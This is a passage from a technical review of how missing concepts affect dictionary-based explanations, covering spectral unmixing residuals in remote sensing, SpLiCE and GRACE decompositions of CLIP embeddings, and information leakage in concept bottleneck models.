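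Requiring several neighbouring pixels to share a feature would remove much of the noise and many faulty readings, but it could also miss the smallest panels in the test, which were 1 metre wide and covered at most 44% of a pixel.

Spurious endmembers are less harmful if the shares cannot be negative. In a simulation, Heinz and Chang mixed dry grass and red soil, with 10% creosote leaves in a few pixels, and then added two absent shrubs to the library. Creosote estimates became much worse under both ordinary least squares and the version that only required shares to sum to one. Methods that enforced non-negative shares during the fit remained much more accurate because they could set the absent shrubs' shares to zero.

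### Keeping the library short on purpose

Some researchers deliberately leave materials out of the library so that their signal stays in the residual. Sousa, Brodrick and colleagues (*The Spectral Mixture Residual*, 2022) fitted each pixel with a small library of generic spectra, then analysed the residual instead of each spectrum's share of the pixel. They wanted to study subtle properties of leaves, which the much larger differences between soil, plants and shadow usually hide.

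Tests of the idea used simulated mixtures of field spectra, aerial images and satellite data. In the near-infrared, the average correlation between bands fell from 0.94 in the original spectra to 0.04 in the residuals. The number of dimensions needed to explain 99% of the variation rose from 4 to 13. Removing the dominant materials clearly left more varied data, but these figures alone don't show that the data were useful, because pure noise also has low correlations and needs many dimensions. Better evidence is that the residual separated plant traits from land cover and made faint absorption features easier to see.

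*Characterizing Sparse Spectral Diversity Within a Homogenous Background* (2025) applies the same method to the oil field at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. The researchers fitted an image with 4-metre pixels using only three endmembers: green vegetation, dead vegetation, and dark surfaces such as water and shadow. They then used the UMAP algorithm to place pixels with similar residuals close together.

Roads, pipelines and buildings formed a group that separated cleanly from the tundra, although none of them had an endmember. The separation was less clear when the researchers gave UMAP the original spectra instead of the residuals. The group also included some natural features along lakeshores, so an unusual residual did not prove that something was man-made. With some settings, UMAP also formed small groups from faults in the image that ran in lines along the aircraft's path.

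The method stopped working when the researchers blurred the image to a resolution of about 30 metres, roughly that of many satellites. An object that fills a 4-metre pixel covers about 2% of a 30-metre one, and its contribution to the residual shrinks in proportion. Reducing the number of wavelength bands affected the results less, although the man-made materials no longer separated completely.

The study worked without labelled pixels, so it reports no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. These rates matter because missing materials are often rare. In Heinz and Chang's panel image, for example, each panel material covered a total area equal to about 6 of the 4,096 pixels. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the background would produce about 40 false alarms, several times the number of pixels one material could fill.

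### Errors that leave little residual

Low error is normal even with a very short library. The Prudhoe Bay study cites earlier work in which soil or rock, green vegetation and dark surfaces fit more than 99% of land pixels with a root-mean-square error below 5%. The main exceptions included salt deposits, shallow water, snow and ice. The land contains more than three materials, so a fit this good is very weak evidence that the library is complete.

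The main evidence against relying on residuals comes from a 1994 study by Smith and colleagues. *A new tool for variable multiple endmember spectral mixture analysis (VMESMA)* (García-Haro, Sommer and Kemper, 2005) reports that the study found that variation in the endmembers' spectra mostly changes the estimated shares and adds little to the error.

A difference in brightness can change the estimated mixture without leaving a residual. Suppose a patch of soil is 20% darker than the library's version at every wavelength. If the library includes a completely black shade endmember, the patch fits perfectly as 80% soil and 20% shade, even if it is in full sunlight. Variation in a random direction would mostly appear in the residual, so the 1994 result suggests that real variation tends to resemble changes in the mixture.

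A missing material can go undetected in the same way. García-Haro and colleagues give the example of dry grass, whose spectrum resembles a mixture of shade, green leaves and soil. This is compatible with the Jasper Ridge result, since such a mixture can match dry plants closely overall and still leave small traces of lignin and cellulose in the residual at particular wavelengths. Those traces would not show up in the total error, and a sensor with a few broad bands might not record them at all.

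Jasper Ridge also provides an example of a missed detection. In a later analysis, Roberts and colleagues let each pixel have its own pair of endmembers, and 12 pairs fitted more than 92% of the image within the limits they set. The most common pair, shade and green vegetation, covered both forests and water. Water is dark, so shade could stand in for it and the water pixels fitted within the limits.

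García-Haro and colleagues therefore look for problems in the shares as well as the residual. Their software allows negative shares, which can reveal a bad fit, and users can compare the shares with field observations. Where the residual or the shares look wrong, users extract new endmembers from that area and fit it again. These checks would catch some errors that leave no residual, but they would catch the sunlit soil that appears as 20% shade only if someone visited the site.

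### What a large or small residual can establish

If a residual is clearly larger than the noise, then the listed spectra, combined under the method's rules, do not fully explain the pixel. Something may be missing, but there are other possible causes. The algebra suggests some ways to tell them apart:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Missing material | The same shape of residual recurs alongside different listed materials |
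| Variation in a listed material | The residual grows with that material's weight |
| Light bouncing between two materials | The residual is largest where both are abundant |
| Sensor fault | The residual follows detector lines or the flight path |
| Sparsity penalty | The residual shrinks when the selected spectra are refitted without the penalty |

These patterns can mislead. For example, moss that grows on only one kind of soil would look like variation in that soil. Confirming a new material takes independent evidence, such as a ground sample or an absorption feature with a known chemical cause.

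A small residual can limit how much of a particular missing material a pixel contains, but only if researchers know the material's spectrum. Without noise, the material's strength cannot exceed the length of the residual divided by sin θ, where θ is again the angle between its spectrum and the span of the endmembers. With a residual of 0.05, moss at 37 degrees from the span could have a strength of at most 0.08, which almost rules it out. But a material only 3 degrees from the span could have a strength of up to 0.96, so the same residual barely limits how much of it the pixel contains.

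This limit is useful only when the library is small. For the 481-mineral library used at Cuprite, θ is probably zero for any missing mineral, so the formula sets no limit. The same problem would arise with a concept dictionary that has more atoms than the activation has dimensions.

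## Image models described with a fixed vocabulary of words

SpLiCE has such a dictionary, with 15,000 atoms for CLIP vectors of only 512 numbers. Most of the evidence on missing words therefore comes from replacing CLIP's vectors with SpLiCE's reconstructions and checking which tasks still work, rather than from the size of the residual.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption receive vectors that point in similar directions. A program can then classify a photograph by choosing the phrase, such as "A photo of a poodle", whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled training photographs.

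### Building the dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues built their dictionary and fitted images to it in six steps:

1. They counted the words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, the image collection behind most versions of CLIP, after filtering out explicit material.
2. They removed near-duplicates until no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose vector was that close to the average of its two words.
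3. They kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases.
4. They subtracted the average image vector from each image and the average dictionary vector from each atom, then rescaled everything to length one.
5. They fitted each image with the non-negative lasso, setting the penalty so that 5 to 20 phrases usually received weight.
6. To get a vector that could replace the original, they rescaled the weighted sum to length one, added the average image vector back and rescaled again.

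The fourth step, centring, deals with the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. Before centring, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images but near zero between an image and a caption. After centring, these averages were zero. To check what the step removes, the researchers described the average image vector with their dictionary and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly concern photographs in general, so centring probably discards little about what a particular photograph shows.

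The rescaling in the last step restores the vector's length but does not fully undo the penalty's effect on the weights, because the penalty shrinks small weights by a larger fraction than large ones.

### Conditions for a short description

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee a sparse description:

- Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
- CLIP's vectors depend on those concepts and ignore non-semantic details, such as lighting, camera angle or the choice between synonyms.
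- The vectors are linear in the concepts, so the vector for a combination is a weighted sum.
- The image and text networks give the same concepts the same vector.

They do not claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. The formal proof in their appendix also needs a fifth condition, that each concept's vector is the vector of an individual word. This amounts to assuming a complete dictionary, so the proof does not cover a photograph of something the vocabulary has no word for.

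"Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)" tests linearity by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank one and rebuilding the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. For ImageNet photographs, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to the expected equal shares, but the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors was only 0.76. If the weights were least-squares fits, the sum reproduced about 58% of the actual vector's squared length, even though both component vectors were known exactly. Joined captions did better, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Shrinking the images and adding blank space may explain part of the shortfall, but some of SpLiCE's reconstruction error could come from the assumption of linearity rather than from the vocabulary.

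### Words the vocabulary lacks

Many of ImageNet's classes are animals that are hard to name in two words, such as the red-breasted merganser (a duck) and the American Staffordshire terrier. Zero-shot accuracy rose markedly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, which is good evidence that short lists of ordinary words had left out some information about these animals.

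However, the class names are also the possible answers in the test, so adding them lets a reconstruction identify the right answer almost directly. A useful control would add the same number of animal names that are not ImageNet classes. If accuracy rose nearly as much, the original vocabulary was too limited to describe animals in general, but if it hardly rose, the benefit came from having the exact names.

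The size of the vocabulary mattered more than its source, at least for the broader categories of CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words from the captions of MSCOCO, another image collection, performed almost exactly like 10,000 words from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered classification accuracy but left the cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals unchanged, so measuring cosine similarity alone can fail to reveal a loss of words that affects classification.

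A vocabulary that language models had written for earlier methods did significantly worse than the LAION one on both measures. Bhalla and colleagues credit their large vocabulary, which they did not tailor to any task, but the comparison does not show whether its size or its content made the difference. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, which also uses a fixed vocabulary but learns from many images how to weight it. On videos of human activities, however, 414 concepts from GPT-5.4 did about as well as 700 from human-written captions.

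Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary, and most of their results support this. Overall accuracy on ImageNet, for example, differed by less than a percentage point between a vocabulary from ImageNet captions and the LAION vocabulary. The main exception is a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, where GRACE classified 32% of images correctly with the ImageNet vocabulary but only 25% with the LAION one. Like the results for the animal classes, this suggests that a general vocabulary is weakest where categories are narrow.

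Leaving rare concepts out of the vocabulary may matter less than this suggests, because CLIP also handles them less well. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that CLIP retrieves concepts less accurately if they are rare in web training data. A vocabulary chosen by word frequency leaves out the same concepts. For some of them, the image vector may contain little information that the missing word could describe.

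### The retriever again

CLIP may not represent the curly-coated retriever separately, and the same doubt applies to words that are in the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP may use "lemon" as a more compact form of "yellow" and "fruit". If "lemon" were missing from the dictionary, "yellow" and "fruit" could replace it, but this would not show that CLIP had combined them.

To help settle the question, researchers could fit many photographs of the breed, average the residuals, and compare the average with the residuals of new photographs of the breed. If CLIP has a separate direction for the breed that the three phrases only partly reproduce, the new residuals should point the same way as the average and differ from those of other black dogs with curly coats. If CLIP composes the breed entirely from the three listed features, this pattern should not appear. The test would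 miss a separate direction that lies within the span of the phrases.

User ratings are weak evidence that a description names the concepts a model uses. In a user study, participants found SpLiCE's word lists more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two other methods. But they judged how well the words suited the photographs, so a good substitute for a concept missing from the vocabulary would also score highly.

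Some words that look wrong are accurate. The phrase "lilac flowers" appeared prominently for monarch butterflies, and the researchers found purple flowers in nearly half of the photographs. But the word "doll" appeared for women in kimonos, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its training captions. It could also be spurious selection, where "doll" stands in for some aspect of traditional dress that no phrase captured well.

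### Accurate classification from inaccurate vectors

SpLiCE's reconstructions often classify images nearly as well as the original vectors. With 20 to 35 phrases per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on a collection of 101 object categories and from 67% to 66% on one of scenes. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 62% to 43% in Peirone and colleagues' test, and SpLiCE scored 51% there on a measure of how well it preserved CLIP's own predictions. Missing names for narrow categories may be one cause, but ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so any error is more likely to change the predicted class.

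The match to the original vectors was much poorer. Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. The real words gave far better classification than the random vectors, but their cosine similarity to the original vectors was often no higher.

A random dictionary of this size is a stronger baseline than it sounds. In 512 dimensions, ten atoms picked at random would capture about 2% of a vector's squared length, but the best ten of 15,000 random atoms would capture roughly a fifth. If the comparison used vectors with the average image added back, every dictionary also scored higher for that reason, because with an average similarity of 0.3 between images, the average vector alone would have a cosine of about 0.55 with a typical image.

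If images are mostly sums of word meanings, real words should still do better than random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the result to a failure of their second condition. They believe CLIP's vectors also contain non-semantic "noise", which a vocabulary of meanings cannot reproduce and zero-shot classification does not require.

Missing concepts could produce the same pattern. A photograph's vector might encode a breed, a style of furniture or an unusual texture that no short list of phrases describes. Omitting this detail would lower the cosine similarity but would not affect results on a test of whether the picture shows a dog or a chair. The gain from adding ImageNet's class names shows that at least some of the loss was semantic.

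*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fixed vocabulary can make some error unavoidable. The total reconstruction error is at least σ × δ, where δ is the smallest error with which the vocabulary can rebuild the true concept vectors, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of each image's true concept weights. Roughly, σ is small if some combination of concepts hardly varies between images.

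The theorem does not explain SpLiCE's poor match, because it allows any number of words and negative weights. Under those rules, 15,000 phrases can almost certainly rebuild every vector in 512 dimensions, so δ and the guaranteed error are both zero. SpLiCE's error comes from its limits on the number, size and sign of the weights. A missing word can still add to that error if replacing it takes more phrases than the limits allow.

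Another result from Bhalla and colleagues fits this account. When they let each description use 512 phrases, ImageNet accuracy returned to CLIP's own 55.2%. The vocabulary presumably still lacked the names of some breeds, but combinations of other phrases carried enough information to identify the classes. However, a description of 512 phrases is far too long to read, and many of the phrases probably have nothing to do with the image.

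Zhao and colleagues' method learns its concepts from the image vectors and reconstructs those vectors much more closely than SpLiCE does with a similar number of concepts. But the method starts from directions chosen to minimise reconstruction error, so it would probably reconstruct them better even if SpLiCE's vocabulary were complete. The result therefore doesn't prove that words are missing either.

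Peirone and colleagues offer a third explanation, that text and image vectors are arranged differently in space, so sums of text vectors cannot fully reproduce image vectors. Centring gives the two sets the same average but doesn't change how the vectors are arranged around it, so some library mismatch would remain.

GRACE provides some evidence that a better fit can come with slightly less meaningful weights. It rotates all the word vectors together before rebuilding an image, which adds no words and leaves the angles between them unchanged. In a video test, the rotation raised the score for preserved predictions from 67% to 78%, but the correlation between the method's weights and human judgements of which videos were similar fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

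### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations with photographs of several dog breeds, some with a name in the dictionary and some without, each taken under varied lighting and from varied angles. They would fit every photograph with the same number of phrases, refit without the penalty to remove shrinkage, and compare the residuals. The explanations predict different results:

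| Source of the poor match | Expected residuals |
|---|---|
| Non-semantic content | They follow lighting and camera angle, and largely cancel when averaged over photographs of one breed |
| Missing concept | Photographs of an unnamed breed share a residual, which shrinks when its name joins the dictionary |
| Difference between text and images | Even named breeds leave a shared residual, which shrinks when an average image vector replaces the name's text vector |

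Adding an unrelated breed's name would be a control, because any extra atom can slightly improve a fit. Repeating the test on captions instead of photographs would remove the difference between text and images. This is feasible, since *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies SpLiCE's procedure to CLIP's text vectors. All three sources probably contribute, so it would be useful to measure how much of the residual each accounts for.

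### Removing a concept

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the weights carry the information that their labels suggest. They used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, and set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They then tried to classify the people's gender and whether they wore glasses:

| Classifier and vectors | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP vectors | 98% | 91% |
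| Zero-shot, SpLiCE reconstructions | 97% | 88% |
| Zero-shot, weights on glasses removed | 96% | 69% |
| Trained classifier, SpLiCE weights | 89% | 88% |
| Trained classifier, weights on glasses removed | 85% | 59% |

The edit mostly affected the intended property, so these two words carry much of the information about glasses in the reconstructions. If half the test photographs showed glasses, guessing would score 50%, and the remaining score of 69% would mean that other words also carried some of this information.

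But the test edits only the reconstruction, not CLIP's original vector. A program that used the original vector would still detect glasses 91% of the time. Researchers could test that vector more directly by subtracting only the contribution of "glasses" and keeping the residual. If accuracy stayed near 91%, the residual or other directions would hold enough information to detect glasses without that contribution.

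Peirone and colleagues made a similar edit to descriptions of videos. They removed the concept with the largest weight and compared each video with a similar one before and after the removal. SpLiCE's similarity scores fell sharply, while GRACE's hardly changed because GRACE spreads weight over more concepts. This test measures how much a description depends on one word. The remaining weights came from a fit that included the removed word, so the test does not show what would replace that word if the vocabulary had never contained it.

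*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) presents a method that searches a list of 168 concepts for those that explain an image classifier's mistakes. The researchers created classifiers with known faults, such as one that had learned to associate dogs with beds, and deleted the concept responsible for each fault from the list before running the method. For the bed case, the top suggestions, averaged over 50 mistakes, were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". In almost every scenario, the top suggestions were similarly related to the deleted concept.

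The researchers take this as a sign that a rich enough list can still point to a missing concept. Someone who read the five words together might well guess "bed". But the hint is easier to see for a reader who already knows the answer, and a user who trusted only the first word would look for sofas. As with the minerals at Cuprite, whether a related word is good enough depends on what the user does with it.

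### Random words

Concept bottleneck models classify an image from its score on each word in a fixed vocabulary. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested whether nonsense vocabularies work as well as real words. If they do, good performance is little evidence that the words are right. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy exceeded 85% even when the words were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

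This happened because both steps were linear. If a matrix A turns an image vector x into word scores and a matrix B turns those into class scores, the class scores are BAx, the same as applying the single matrix BA to the image vector. Enough word scores can carry all the information in the image vector, whatever their labels. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the scoring network, using random words lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

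SpLiCE is less exposed to this problem because it keeps only a few non-negative weights, and it did classify poorly with a random dictionary. But that dictionary contained random vectors. Nonsense words encoded by CLIP's text network would be a harder test, since their vectors would share whatever structure the network gives to all text.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a vocabulary before training. For each image, they take the 100 words with the highest similarity scores and calculate the entropy of those scores, which is low when a few words dominate and reaches 4.61 when all the scores are equal. On the ImageNet images, relevant words scored 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On photographs of 200 bird species, even attributes that people had chosen for those birds scored 4.31, compared with 4.49 for Roman law terms, so by this measure the bird vocabulary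 was only slightly more selective than an irrelevant one.

Performance also stops improving long before a vocabulary is complete. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports how often a concept-based model agrees with CLIP's first choice when its vocabulary is a random sample of 4,751 concepts:

| Concepts | Agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|
| 250 | 69% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
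| 2,000 | 92% |
| 4,751 (all) | 93% |

Removing more than half the concepts barely changed the result. The levelling off may depend more on the size of the vectors (1,024 numbers in this version of CLIP) than on the meaning of the words. In a similar comparison, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that carefully ranked concepts beat random selections when the vocabulary was small, but that random selections caught up as the vocabulary grew.

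*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a different test, which erases every concept in the vocabulary from the model's internal state. If too few predictions change, the vocabulary is missing something the model uses. But a long vocabulary could pass without containing the right concepts, because enough random directions would together cover the whole space, and erasing them all would also change the predictions.

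### Human-chosen and learned concepts compared

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares concepts that people chose with concepts that sparse autoencoders learned from the same image models. A *concept cone* is the set of all vectors that can be built by adding a dictionary's atoms with non-negative weights. If a learned cone contains the direction of a human-chosen concept, its atoms can rebuild that concept even if no single atom matches it.

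Their *coverage* score codes each human-chosen direction as a sparse, non-negative sum of learned atoms and measures how much of its squared length the sum reproduces. A second score, R², measures how well the learned weights predict the human-chosen concepts' scores across images. As a check, they repeated both measurements with an untrained autoencoder whose atoms were random. These are the results on ImageNet for three image models:

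| Image model | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random atoms rebuilt the human-chosen directions far better than the trained ones but predicted the concepts much less well. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random atoms spread out in all directions and form a wide cone, which inflates coverage. Like the cosine similarity results for SpLiCE's random dictionary, this shows that a dictionary can rebuild a concept's vector without containing anything that corresponds to the concept.

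For ViT and DINOv2, by contrast, the trained dictionaries reproduced about 1% of the human-chosen directions' squared length, but their weights predicted most of the variation in the concept scores. A concept can therefore seem absent from a dictionary when researchers compare vectors, even though the weights contain much of the information about it. This may be because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction the concept adds to an activation.

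R² alone is not decisive either, because on the bird photographs, with ResNet-50, even the random autoencoder reached 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the trained one. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading several scores together and caution that human-chosen concepts are a partial and biased reference. A learned atom that matches none of them may be meaningless, or it may represent a concept that people didn't list.

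The vocabulary problem remains when the dictionary is learned first and its atoms are named afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and labels each atom with the closest of 20,000 common English words. The autoencoder might learn an atom for the curly-coated retriever, but the list of single words does not include that name, and the label might well be "poodle". *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a direction for "a red apple" is labelled just "apple" or "red". It therefore describes each direction with a sparse sum of several words, which works for the apple because both words are in the list. For the retriever, this method would probably produce something like SpLiCE's original three phrases.

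## Concept bottleneck models with concepts removed

SpLiCE describes an existing model, so a word missing from its vocabulary distorts the description but doesn't change the model. A concept bottleneck model has its list of concepts built in. If the list lacks something the task requires, the model can learn to encode it in the listed concepts, which may then no longer mean what their names suggest.

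### Training and correcting the model

A concept encoder scores each named concept from 0 to 1, and a head turns the scores into an answer. Training requires examples with the right answer and the right value for each concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to do it:

- *Independent training* fits the two parts separately, so the head learns from the true concept values.
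- *Sequential training* fits the encoder first and then trains the head on the encoder's scores.
- *Joint training* fits both parts together by minimising the task loss plus λ_c times the concept loss.

The task loss penalises wrong answers and the concept loss penalises wrong scores. The weight λ_c, which is unrelated to the sparsity penalty λ, sets the strength of *concept supervision*. A *soft* model passes its scores to the head unchanged, while a *hard* model first rounds them to 0 or 1, and its two parts are trained independently.

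A person can *intervene* by correcting a score. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs the model missed can set the bone spur score to 1, and the head then recalculates the answer. Researchers test this by replacing scores with the true values, a few at a time, and checking whether accuracy rises.

Each score is trained to predict its concept, but this training doesn't prevent it from also carrying other information, called *leakage*. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case, the part of the model reserved for one concept could encode the entire input and still predict that concept.

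### Recognising reptiles without "has scales"

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives "has scales" as an example of a concept that a model needs to recognise reptiles. Suppose an invented dataset contains 40 egg-laying lizards, 20 newts and 40 dogs, and the concept list includes "lays eggs" and "has four legs" but not "has scales". Lizards and newts have the same values for both concepts, so the best possible rule labels both as reptiles and classifies 80 of the 100 animals correctly.

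A soft model can do better. Suppose its "lays eggs" score is 0.99 for lizards, 0.80 for newts and 0.01 for dogs. Every score is correct when rounded, but a head that predicts "reptile" only for scores above 0.9 classifies all 100 animals correctly. The "lays eggs" score then also carries information about whether an animal has scales.

Joint training encourages this leakage. If both losses are the usual cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), a head given only the true concepts has an average task loss of at least 0.38. Leakage can bring that close to zero. Lowering the newts' score from 0.99 to 0.80 raises the average concept loss for "lays eggs" by only 0.04, so this lowers the total loss as long as λ_c is below about 9. Lowering the score only to 0.95 adds even less concept loss, and the limit on λ_c rises to about 46. Stronger supervision may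 therefore just make the hidden signal smaller, as long as the head can still detect it.

Suppose the encoder wrongly gives one newt a "lays eggs" score of 0.30. The head correctly classifies the newt as "not a reptile". If a user corrects the score to its true value of 1, the head switches to "reptile", which is wrong. Replacing every score with its true value would lower the model's accuracy from 100% to 80%.

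A post-hoc dictionary without "has scales" could also give a misleading list, but the model would still recognise reptiles as before, and adding the missing atom could fix the list. Adding a "has scales" score to the trained bottleneck model would not fix "lays eggs", because the encoder and head have both learned to use the "lays eggs" score as a sign of scales. Researchers would have to retrain the model.

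The closest parallel in remote sensing is probably DANSER, which adjusts its library spectra during the fit. The parallel is loose because DANSER limits how much a spectrum can change, whereas the concept loss only penalizes distortion.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If c is a concept's true value, ĉ the model's score for it and y the right answer, the concept's *task leakage* is

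max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the reptile example, knowing whether an animal really lays eggs removes 43% of the uncertainty about whether it is a reptile. The leaking score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.57. A second measure, *interconcept leakage*, checks whether the scores reveal more about one another than the true values do.

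Both measures were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. Across eight datasets, task leakage also correlated with how much accuracy models lost when researchers corrected every concept, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

Leakage can go completely undetected in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with ten times as much concept supervision as the other. Both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, the strongly supervised model stayed accurate, but the other model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Its scores were already correct when rounded, so replacing them removed little except the extra information in the decimals.

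To study incomplete sets, the researchers removed concepts from five datasets. They first trained a head on the true values of the remaining concepts, to see how well those concepts could predict the answer without leakage:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Simple 2D shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
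| Simple 3D shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained soft models on each dataset with weak, medium and strong concept supervision. The incomplete set produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With weak supervision, models with incomplete sets were about as accurate as those with complete sets, because the scores carried the missing information, but their accuracy fell with strong supervision.

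Strengthening supervision reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When λ_c was above about 10, some models failed to learn the task or began to leak more again. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if the available concepts can't predict the answer and nobody can label more, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion. Most real concept sets are incomplete, and few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for the sake of interpretability. A useful model therefore needs some way to use information that its concepts lack. The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

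- *Sufficiency*: the model keeps all the information about the answer that the input contains and the listed concepts lack.
- *Localisation*: what a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the model that a correction changes.

The main experiments use 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The complete set has 112 attributes in 28 groups, such as wing colour, and is enough to identify every species. The incomplete set keeps seven groups, with 22 attributes in total.

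With the incomplete set, correcting the concepts no longer improved several kinds of model: jointly trained models, *hybrid* models with 500 unnamed units alongside the concept scores, and concept embedding models trained without corrections. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. With all 112 attributes, corrections did improve the leaky models, although the embedding models trained without corrections improved only slightly. The missing concepts were therefore at least part of the cause.

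Other leaky models still responded to corrections with the incomplete set, including hybrid models with few unnamed units and embedding models trained with random corrections. This suggested adding, as a remedy, the task loss that the model would have if every concept score were correct. With this *endpoint loss*, the hybrid model with 500 unnamed units responded well to corrections. Before any corrections, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with very little leakage. Its concept scores were almost as accurate as the independent model's.

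The missing attributes explain only part of that 26-point gap. The head that Parisini and colleagues trained on the true values of 22 bird attributes reached 83.6%, so much of the low-leakage model's shortfall probably comes from errors in predicting the attributes it has. The unnamed units may help by compensating for those errors as well as by supplying missing information.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models use concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in the hybrid model's head were also among the five largest in the low-leakage model's. The average was 4.45 between two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points, and only 2.01 between the low-leakage model and a hybrid model trained without the endpoint loss.

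This is good evidence that the endpoint loss makes the hybrid model use the named concepts in a similar way, but weaker evidence about how much those concepts contribute to the answer. An unnamed unit whose values are ten times as large has the same effect with a tenth of the weight, and 500 small contributions can add up to a large one.

The paper also argues that leaky models are no worse in this respect because, with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a hard model's answer follows entirely from the concept values it shows, even if it is often wrong, while a leaky model's head uses information the user can't see.

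### When true corrections make answers worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that meeting the two conditions for benign leakage does not make corrections safe.

In the reptile example, suppose an unnamed unit records whether the "lays eggs" score and the presence of scales agree (both yes or both no). The head can combine the score with this unit to determine whether the animal has scales. If the encoder wrongly scores "lays eggs" as no for a newt, the unit records "agree", and the head correctly infers that the newt has no scales. If a user then corrects the score to yes, the unit still records "agree", so the head infers that the newt has scales.

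The proof applies this mechanism to a numerical answer that depends on both a listed concept and a missing one. Localisation holds exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, yet the correction can do any amount of harm because the missing concept can have any weight in the answer. The correction makes each wrong answer further off but does not increase the number of wrong answers, so the result is less serious for a yes-or-no question than it sounds.

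The researchers then tested how often corrections do harm in practice, using the same bird photographs. They generated 210 sets of 50 attributes from the dataset's full list of 312 and measured how incomplete each set was:

1. They trained a simple linear classifier to identify the species from the true values of the 50 attributes.
2. They measured its cross-entropy on photographs that it had not trained on.
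3. They divided this by the cross-entropy of a classifier that knew only how common each species was.

A result of 0 would mean that the attributes identify every species, and a result of 1 would mean that they do not help. The measure also counts errors in the attribute labels and the limits of a linear classifier as incompleteness. The researchers chose 80 of the 210 sets, with values from 0.60 to 0.86, and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders.

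With ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes made the models slightly worse on average. Cross-entropy rose by 0.0198, meaning that the typical probability given to the right bird species fell by about 2%. A drop this small would matter little to most users, but the corrections should have made the models much better.

Training with the endpoint loss turned the increase into a decrease of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. That figure counts any increase in loss above 0.00000001, so it is a poor measure of how serious the harm was. The largest increase averaged 0.0054, or about half a percent of the typical probability. The endpoint loss trains the head on fully corrected scores, but a user who corrects three attributes gives it a mixture of true values and the encoder's own scores.

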